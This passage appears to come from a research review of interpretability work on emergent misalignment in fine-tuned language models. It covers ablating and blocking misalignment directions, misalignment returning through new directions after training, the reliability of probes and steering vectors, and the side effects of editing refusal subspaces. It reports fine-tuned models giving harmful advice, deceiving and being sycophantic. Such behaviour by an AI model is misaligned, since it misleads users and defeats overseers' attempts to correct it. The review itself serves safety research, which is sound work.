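| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

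Directions from advice and chat datasets closely match each other, but they mostly don't match directions from code datasets. The exception is medical advice rewritten as code, whose direction has a cosine of 0.46 with that of the original advice. Random directions in spaces this large rarely have cosines beyond 0.05, so these two are clearly related, but a cosine of 0.46 means each accounts for only about 21% of the other's squared length.

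The ablation test used an Olmo model that was trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, a causal fraction of 71%. Ablating the direction from the model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, a causal fraction of −241%.

Because the two directions are almost perpendicular, ablating the code direction barely changed the activation's component along the medical one, so the increase must have come from something else. The code direction may have carried information that kept the medical model's answers harmless, or removing it may have disturbed the model as many other edits would. Ablating a random direction would help separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include one. It does show that an auditor can't assume that removing a misalignment direction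 found in one model will make another safer, even when both started from the same checkpoint.

The code direction probably reflects more than noise. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of four model families, used secure code as a control. On its measure of separability, the adapter trained on insecure code scored 99.6%, while an otherwise identical adapter trained on secure code scored 50.0%.

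The disagreement with Soligo and colleagues may be partly because they trained low-rank adapters, while Li and colleagues trained all the weights. Nadaf describes a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt in which a low-rank adapter trained on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model's activations toward a persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because Li's fully fine-tuned models still agreed closely when their datasets shared a format.

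### Predicting the effect of rewording

A direction that explains misalignment should also predict when a model will give a misaligned answer. Li and colleagues tested this by making small changes to the eight standard questions, appending random tokens in one test and paraphrasing in another. In the first test, they made 200 versions of each question, sampled 30 answers to each version and had a judge score how evil the answers were. The tokens left the meaning largely unchanged, but the average score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

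They compared three predictors of these changes. The first was the activation's distance from the training data, which the next subsection explains. The second was its projection onto a mean-difference direction, built in the same way as Soligo's. For the third, they fitted a new direction v by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), using the original model's activations on 822 other prompts to predict the fine-tuned model's scores:

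predicted evilness = (h − μ_train)·v

Here μ_train is the average activation on the training data. The table gives rank correlations with the measured scores, averaged over the eight questions. If distance predicted the scores well, its correlation would be strongly negative.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Mean-difference direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
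| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Appended tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Appended tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Appended tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

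The mean-difference direction did well in one case, with a correlation of 0.69, and poorly or moderately in the others. The fitted direction did better in every case, but its correlations for paraphrases were only 0.33 to 0.42.

The fitted direction is also a single direction, so the mean-difference direction's poor predictions don't show that one dimension is too few. Part of the problem is how researchers choose the direction. A difference of means compares only misaligned and aligned answers, so it also picks up anything else that separates the two groups, such as topic or style. The regression uses a graded score for every prompt, but it only predicts misalignment. To show that the fitted direction controls misalignment, Li and colleagues would also have to ablate the direction or steer along it.

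### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, and recorded a middle-layer activation at the last token of each. They defined a prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the average training activation. They then fine-tuned the model, scored its answers, sorted the prompts by distance, and averaged the scores in bins of at most 20 prompts.

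In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so fine-tuning created the pattern. They could also use activations from before fine-tuning to predict a model's alignment scores on individual prompts afterward.

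The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Averaging within bins removes much of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also report the best layer for each model, although the pattern held across many layers. The prompts closest to the three advice datasets were the most open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. For insecure code, distance was not strongly related to open-endedness but still correlated with evilness.

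The choice of distance measure also matters. In a Gemma model trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation of the opposite sign, because activations varied a lot in length between prompts but barely in angle.

Li and colleagues use the distance pattern to argue against the persona explanation. They made four original models behave badly with either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation was −0.08 with the prompt and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuning on insecure code. But the models differed widely. With the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

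A dependence on distance is also compatible with a single misalignment direction. A rank-one adapter adds s(a·x)b, which always points along b but is larger when the input x resembles a. If the training data determine a, the adapter could push every activation the same way but have the most effect on prompts closest to that data. Li's models had no such adapter, but full fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

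### A persona subspace shared across domains

The results on code are evidence against one universal misalignment direction, but a subspace with a few dimensions might still contain the directions from both advice and code. Nadaf tested a version of this idea in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using only the original model to find the subspace.

For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The four main directions of these differences formed a subspace for that domain. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces.

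Nadaf then edited the low-dimensional core that the domains shared, and compared each edit with one that used a random subspace of the same rank or a random vector of the same size.

| Edit | Misaligned answers, or share removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to the original model, strongest coherent dose | 0.0% rises to 45.4% | No misalignment |
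| Remove it only when the fine-tuned model answers | 36% of the misalignment removed | −1.6% |

Adding the shared subspace was therefore enough to induce misalignment, and removing it during training prevented misalignment. Removing it after the model was misaligned eliminated only about a third of the effect (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Other directions may account for the rest, or the edit may have been too weak. Ablating Soligo's direction removed almost all of the misalignment in one model, but Soligo took the direction from that misaligned model and ablated it at every layer. Nadaf took the subspace from the original model and edited only three layers.

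Removing the subspace may have produced the 0.0% by taking away the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than by removing misalignment specifically. The model also stopped learning the bad advice it was trained on, and adherence to that task fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish between these explanations.

### Misalignment that returns after blocking

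Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent misalignment without losing the trained task. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used steering tests to choose 20 sparse-autoencoder latents at layer 20 that could both induce and suppress misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on strengthening those latents:

loss = task loss + λ Σ_k max(0, z_k,tuned − z_k,original)²

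The penalty has the opposite sign for latents that misalignment weakens. It is zero unless training moves a latent in the harmful direction, so it does not restrict other learning.

After ordinary fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice, 40% of the model's answers on a held-out test were misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 lowered this to 21%, and λ = 100,000 lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. An intermediate strength worked best across six training domains. On average, it removed 93% of the misalignment, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the trained task by about 4%. The latents came from the financial model alone but transferred well to other kinds of advice.

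Those results came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They tested where it came from:

- Freezing all layers after layer 20 did not stop the return, so those layers did not have to learn a way around the penalty.
- Patching the original model's entire layer-20 activation into the relapsed model, at each token it generated, eliminated the misalignment. What drove the behavior was therefore already present at layer 20.
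- Searching the relapsed model for causal latents turned up new ones at the same layer. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower over repeated training.

In the relapsed model, the information had apparently moved into directions that the penalty did not cover. A high causal fraction applies only to the model that researchers measured, and further training may produce the same behavior through other directions. Glass and colleagues saw a similar result with refusal, which came back after fine-tuning even though the edit to the weights stayed almost intact.

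Complete removal may be harder to get around than a penalty. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass when the shared persona subspace was absent throughout training, but that edit had also eliminated the trained behavior. Signed steering can even make misalignment worse. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.

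### Answer length and repeated repair

Misalignment can also seem to disappear for reasons that have little to do with its representation. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in a misaligned GPT-4o with 35 steps of training on secure code. Rao and colleagues studied what happens when someone tries to misalign a repaired model again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

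About 40 safe examples removed the misalignment. The second round of risky advice did not bring it back when the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

The artifact therefore explains the apparent immunity but not emergent misalignment itself, which Nadaf reproduced with both rank-one and larger adapters. Nadaf's abstract makes the stronger claim that rapid realignment largely disappears, but Nadaf also notes that the misalignment rate still fell during the safe phase after the correction.

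Rao and colleagues also tracked the adapter's direction during training. Turner and colleagues had described a sudden rotation when misalignment began. Rao and colleagues saw a rotation around step 200 in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior, and later phases had many smaller rotations. They tested one dataset without repeated runs or a null model, so this is weak evidence against the earlier finding. Still, it suggests that a simple-looking event in the adapter does not reliably indicate a change in behavior.

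### Shared attention heads

Two models can have similar misalignment directions even if different components produce them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They patched each head's output from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far the layer-23 activation moved toward that model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked in the top five on this measure in all three models.

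Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads | Causal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% |

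The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen heads. In the medical model, they also lowered misalignment, so only about 11 points of the 16-percentage-point drop were specific to the chosen heads.

The heads accounted for less of the activation change than of the behavior in all three models. Patching them into the original model reproduced 22% of the shift toward the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. However, the behavior shares come from the reverse edit, and breaking a behavior is often easier than restoring it.

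The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Moving their outputs from one misaligned model to another recovered on average 59% to 119% of their usual effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that models fine-tuned on different advice can use some of the same components. It does not answer Li's objection, because none of the three models was fine-tuned on code. The behavioral test also used only nine prompts, and all the answers that defined the misalignment directions came from the medical model.

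### Low rates and imperfect judges

Many of these percentages are based on few misaligned answers. Rao and colleagues tested each checkpoint with 50 answers to each of the eight questions. In a test of that size, Li's rates of 4.48%, 1.30% and 15.28% would be about 18, 5 and 61 misaligned answers. The increase from ablating the code direction is too large to be sampling noise. The decrease from ablating the model's own direction is less certain, especially since answers to the same question tend to be similar and there are only eight questions.

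Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Nadaf cites an attempt to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, which found it consistently in only two. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, less often than models trained on the same code with an educational framing (4.5% to 8.0%). Emergent misalignment was originally defined by the opposite difference between these two groups, which can vanish or reverse when the rates are this low.

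The judges add further error. In a sample of 200 answers, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between their judge's scores and human ones, and about the same agreement with two other language models. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct scores, so a rate calculated with a cutoff at 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

The direction of an effect seems more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recomputed misalignment rates from 509,453 judged answers using cutoffs from 20 to 40. In over 96% of comparisons, the training it studied changed misalignment in the same direction at every cutoff.

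The coherence requirement can also distort the rates. When Nadaf increased the dose of the persona subspace beyond the coherent range, the measured misalignment rate fell, but 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. An ablation could similarly appear to remove a model's misalignment by making its harmful answers incoherent.

A single misalignment rate also combines different behaviors. Domingues and colleagues measured eight of them, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in 104 combinations of model and training dataset. The rate on the standard eight questions correlated strongly with the average change in behavior (0.84), but left 40.5% of the variance in the models' behavior profiles unexplained. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior, on a scale where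 1 is the largest possible increase.

Of all the behaviors, the standard rate explained deception worst, with an R² of 0.28. An ablation that brings the rate on the eight questions close to zero could therefore leave much of an increase in deception in place, so researchers would have to measure deception separately.

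## Directions that can be read from a model but do not reliably steer it

Li and colleagues fitted a misalignment direction that predicts a model's answers, but they did not test whether it also controls them. Researchers usually find such directions by training probes or by taking the difference between average activations. Both methods identify what separates two sets of inputs without measuring how it affects later layers.

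### Why a probe can find information the model does not use

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation h and predicts a property from the score's sign. Training adjusts w and b to separate examples with the property from examples without it, and doesn't use the model's output. In the earlier example with output y = 0.01·x₁ + x₂, suppose x₁ is about +10 for past-tense sentences and −10 for present-tense ones. A probe that reads x₁ will identify the tense almost perfectly, but setting x₁ to zero will change the output by only about 0.1.

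A probe's score may also partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can score well by memorizing which words have which label. Researchers therefore compare its score with a probe's score on a control task that gives each word a random label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds, by removing that information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final activations, projected out the directions the classifier read, and trained another classifier on the result. They repeated this until a new classifier did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they compared how much this worsened BERT's word predictions with the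 effect of removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
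| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries about as well as it could find parts of speech, yet removing the phrase-boundary information did not lower word accuracy, which was about 94% before any removal. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

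BERT's input in this test included the word it was predicting, so much of its 94% accuracy came from copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7%. It fell to 56.9% when they removed the directions for phrase starts and to 56.2% when they removed those for phrase ends, slightly lower than when they removed random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use them.

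### A readable direction with no clear effect on bets

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for the realization effect, a finding from behavioral economics that people take more risk after a loss that is still open (a "paper" loss) than after one they have settled (a "realized" loss). One explanation is that an open loss can still be won back, so a gamble that offers a chance to break even is especially attractive.

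Walsh and Barkett described gains and losses to 25 language models and asked each to wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and give a risk rating from 1 to 5. The framing affected the models' answers, but not the way it affects people's. For example, the models wagered more after larger realized losses than after a small one, whereas people bet less after realized losses.

They then computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average activation on paper framings from the average on realized framings, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. On 756 new pairs, the realized prompt's activation was further along this direction 91% of the time. The same was true in 26 of 28 pairs written by another model. On the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice, this fell to 81%, and the average gap between the paired prompts was only a third as large.

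To test whether the direction could control the model's behavior, they added it at the last token of 648 such prompts. Positive strengths push toward "realized" and negative ones toward "paper".

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk rating | Median change in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 | 0 |
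| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 | 0 |

The average wager rose slightly with pushes both ways along the direction. If the direction controlled wagers, opposite pushes should move them in opposite ways. The size of the natural gap between paired prompts also didn't predict the difference in their wagers (r = 0.07).

The risk ratings are less clear. They fall steadily from the strongest push toward "paper" to the strongest push toward "realized", as expected from the human pattern for losses. But the total fall is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, so it could be noise. The zero medians don't rule out a real effect, because the median change can be zero even when nearly half the answers move in the same direction.

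Walsh and Barkett favor the explanation that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but has little connection to the process that picks a number, which may depend more on default answers and on numbers in the prompt. They also allow that the direction may capture a broad contrast between open and closed situations, or that steering might work better at other layers and token positions.

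They argue that the push was not too weak, because even a weak push should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. This argument is not convincing, because noise would hide the effect of a very weak push at both signs. They also tried only one negative strength. If they measured the gap between paired prompts along the same unit vector, that strength was only about a third of the gap on the wager prompts.

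As a check, they asked Gemma to classify the same scenarios as "realized" or "paper". It answered "realized" 12% of the time at strength −100, 14% without steering and 20% at +100, so the direction has some influence on a question about the status itself. But the unsteered model classified only 52% of scenarios correctly, far below what the direction could read from its activations. (Some of these prompts contained the instruction twice, so the figures are only indicative.)

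### What a truth direction contributes

A direction that clearly affects behavior can still be hard to interpret. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and compared its scores for "True" and "False". At layer 20, a random true statement scored higher along this direction than a random false one 98% of the time.

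They wanted to know which parts of the direction the model uses, so they compared it with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If latent i has activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, the probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the latents once by |w·d_i|, which measures alignment with the probe, and once by how much a small change in f_i changed the gap between the "True" and "False" scores. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 latents, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. To get a larger shared set, they took longer lists and kept the latents that appeared in both. They then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

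| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The entire truth direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| 16 latents selected by a learned mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% | 16% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% | 0.2% |

(The 100% follows from the definition, since removing the direction sets the reading to zero. A separate run gave 6.1% flips for the most aligned latents.)

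Removing the latents closest to the probe changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared latents did, but it flipped about half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. On statements held out from the rankings, removing the shared latents still flipped more answers than removing latents that ranked high only on the probe's list, but the gap was smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%).

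One reason the alignment ranking does badly is that it ignores f_i, the latent's activation. A latent may point almost exactly along w and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active. The learned mask corrects this by selecting latents that account for the probe's reading on actual statements. Although the mask uses no information about the model's output, removing the latents it selects flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. Probes can therefore help find causal latents if one also considers how active the latents are.

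Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the 16 shared latents recover two-thirds of the direction's effect. The last column of the table makes this doubtful, because removing these latents changed the projection onto the truth direction by only 5%. Most of their effect therefore probably came from components perpendicular to it. Removing 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, compared with 18.1% for the direction itself. Removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way.

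The direction distinguishes true statements from false ones, and removing it changes some answers, so it has some effect on what the model says. But about 82% of answers stayed the same without it. The answers were also a poor measure of whether the model tracks truth. Before any edit, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements and was correct on 40%. Removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell to 33%. This imbalance is partly because the model answered "True" far more often to begin with, but 12% of its "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. These latents seem to push the model toward answering "True" whether or not the statement is true.

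The evidence supports the narrower claim that this direction separates true from false statements and affects the model's choice between two words. To show that the model uses the direction to determine what is true, researchers would have to find that changing it alters the model's answers in line with the facts, including on other tasks.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Training can change whether a model uses a property that can be read from its activations. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the pretrained Gemma-3-4B with its instruction-tuned version. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning description of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, then asked the models whether the actions were justified. The framing effect is how much a model's preference for "Yes" over "No" differs between the two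 descriptions.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Framing effect on the answer (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Largest cosine between framing and judgment directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Corresponding angle | about 87° | about 72° |

The judgment direction here is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Yes" minus the row for "No", so moving the final activation along it raises the "Yes" score relative to "No". The average framing difference was nearly perpendicular to this direction at every layer of the pretrained model, but in the tuned model the two began to align after layer 22 and aligned most at layer 25. All nine other instruction-tuned models tested, from three families, also showed a positive framing effect.

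The result for the pretrained model is a clear example of information that a probe can read but that the model does not use for a particular answer. This may be due as much to the question as to the representation, since "Yes" and "No" may not function as verdicts on the story in a model without instruction tuning.

The 87° angle alone does not explain the null result, because a direction perpendicular to the output at one layer can still affect the output if later layers turn it. Konrad and colleagues found such directions in the tuned model. At layer 20, they took the four main dimensions of the framing differences, made them perpendicular to the judgment direction, and removed them. This eliminated 82% of the framing effect, while removing the judgment direction eliminated 20%, and none of 20 random four-dimensional subspaces eliminated more than 23%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors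 Succeed* (2026) does report that steering had no effect for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output.

The angle also did not predict the size of the effect across models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a peak cosine of 0.25, not far below the tuned Gemma's 0.31, but its framing effect was only 3.6 logits.

Steering along the mean framing direction may also work poorly because the effect is spread across several dimensions. In *Shingeki no Features*, a smaller study of Gemma 3 4B that used 40 dilemmas of the same kind, probes detected the framing with up to 80% accuracy after controls for writing style, but steering along the mean framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap in judgments.

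### Directions that steer backward

Steering with a readable direction can also have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) examined the outputs of individual attention heads in three models. For each of five concepts, they computed a head's direction by subtracting its average output on texts without the concept from its average output on texts with it. Some of these directions detected the concept well, but adding them made the model express it less, and subtracting them made the model express it more.

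These reversals were consistent on average over inputs, so flipping a direction's sign can correct them. To find which directions to flip, Torop and colleagues steered one head toward a concept and looked at later heads that also detect it. They flipped the sign if those later heads then registered less of the concept. This test requires no generated text. The correction improved results by between 0.9% and 138% in 27 of 30 experiments with a standard method that steers the heads best at detecting a concept. Torop and colleagues use the later heads' response to diagnose a reversal, not to explain it.

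Another remedy is to train the probe only on directions that have a large effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that this substantially improved steering, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Average effects and single inputs

A steering vector that has the right effect on average can still fail or reverse on many individual inputs. For example, a vector that raises the desired answer's score by 2 on two-thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other third has an average effect of +1.

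Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how reliably steering vectors work in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each of their 40 datasets tested one trait through questions with two possible answers. They computed each trait's steering vector as the average difference between activations at the answer that matched the trait and at the other answer. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. The slope measures how steerable the question is, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

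The answer format caused part of the variation in how well the vectors worked. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the matching answer was equally often "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No". Some vectors still worked much better when the matching answer was one option in a pair rather than the other. This bias differed between datasets and left much of the variation unexplained.

The vectors often worked with changed prompts too, though less well. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This limitation matters because the method is meant to produce behavior that a model does not normally show.

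Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (a different Braun from the one who trained end-to-end dictionaries), examined 36 such datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the activations predicted which datasets would steer well:

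- **Directional agreement:** the activation differences for individual questions point in similar directions.
- **Separation:** activations for matching and non-matching answers form distinct clusters along the steering vector.

A calculation shows why agreement between the individual differences could matter. Suppose each difference has length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is 0.25. The steering vector, which is their mean, then has length √0.25 = 0.5, and its average cosine with the individual differences is also 0.5. If those cosines are all about equal, only about a quarter of each difference's squared length lies along the steering vector. The rest varies between questions, so the vector cannot reproduce it.

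Close agreement among activation differences does not guarantee that their mean will steer the model. In Sharma and Trivedi's stitching tests, the differences agreed closely, but adding their mean left refusal almost unchanged.

Very different vectors can steer the same behavior. Braun and colleagues made vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats. The vectors performed about equally well, although their cosines with each other ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar result across behaviors. The best vector for one target behavior came from a different behavior and had a cosine of −0.42 with the target's own vector. In the same study, steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering affected nearly all of them but often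 made the answers incoherent or off-topic.

Averages are much more dependable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers and strengths for seven behaviors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. The average gains on the old and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. But these were still questions with two fixed answers, and the effect did not always carry over when the models wrote freely. A language-model judge scored the free answers from 0 to 4:

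| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering worked in both directions only for sycophancy. For hallucination, pushing either way made the answers slightly worse.

### Predicting side effects from the angle between directions

The best-known claim that one direction controls a behavior is about refusal. If behaviors have their own directions, one might hope to check a steering vector for side effects by measuring its angles to those directions. On that view, a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction would not affect refusal.

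There is a simple reason to doubt this. Let v_A be the steering vector for behavior A, and let g_A be the gradient of the measured behavior with respect to the activation. For small pushes,

effect of steering A on B ≈ g_B·v_A

effect of steering B on A ≈ g_A·v_B

The cosine between the steering vectors depends on v_A·v_B, which appears in neither expression. For example, let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6, and let g_A = (1, −2) and g_B = (1, 1). Each vector increases its own behavior. Steering with v_A also increases behavior B by 1, but steering with v_B reduces behavior A by 1. No measure of similarity between the vectors could predict both effects, because similarity is the same in either order.

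In June 2026, Sharma (not the Sharma of the stitching study), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested subspaces instead of single directions in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. Their main experiment covered five kinds of request that models refuse, including harmful, sexual and deceptive ones. For each kind, they found a two-dimensional subspace that separated refusing from complying, removed it from the activations, and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing the other kinds.

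The side effects were nearly as large as the intended ones. In Llama-3-8B, removing a subspace changed this preference by 4.06 nats for its own kind of request and by an average of 3.71 nats for the other kinds. Removing random subspaces had effects at least 147 times smaller in all three smaller models. The side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly affected harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspaces for harmful or sexual requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

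Overlap between subspaces helped identify which pairs could affect each other, but not how strongly they did. Its correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, so it explained about 12% and 4% of the variance. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. In several models, effects were larger when the source subspace was also close to the directions most related to the decision to refuse.

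The overlap result is hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues removed those decision-related directions before measuring overlap, but not before making the edits. The edits could therefore affect several kinds of request simply by removing a shared part of the refusal decision that the overlap measure leaves out.

Raj's study, from November, compared the angles between steering vectors with their side effects for seven more varied behaviors, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Raj steered each behavior at seven depths in four models, using a push one-fifth as long as a typical activation, and measured the effect on the other six. Across the 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effect when both kept their signs. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation was 0.04 and not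 significant. Angles were therefore a weak guide to whether a side effect would be positive or negative, and almost no guide to its size.

The broadest test, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), covered 67 behaviors in three models. In between a third and half of the tested pairs of behaviors, steering toward one had a significant side effect on the other. Among pairs where steering worked in both orders and both side effects were significant, 18–26% had side effects with opposite signs, as in the calculation above. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

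Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in steering's side effects on behaviors held out from the fit, and the best of five alternatives reached 23%. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal, so finding that a vector is nearly perpendicular to that direction is not evidence that steering with it is safe.

The side effects had a simple structure. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. Yet when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged.

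Ong and colleagues better predicted the side effects of steering by estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through the model. From unsteered text, they learned a map from activations at the steering layer to activations a few layers later, passed the steering vector through it, and read the result with a probe for each behavior. The method correctly predicted the sign of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as major. It used the probes only to read what steering was likely to change, so they did not have to show that a direction causes a behavior.

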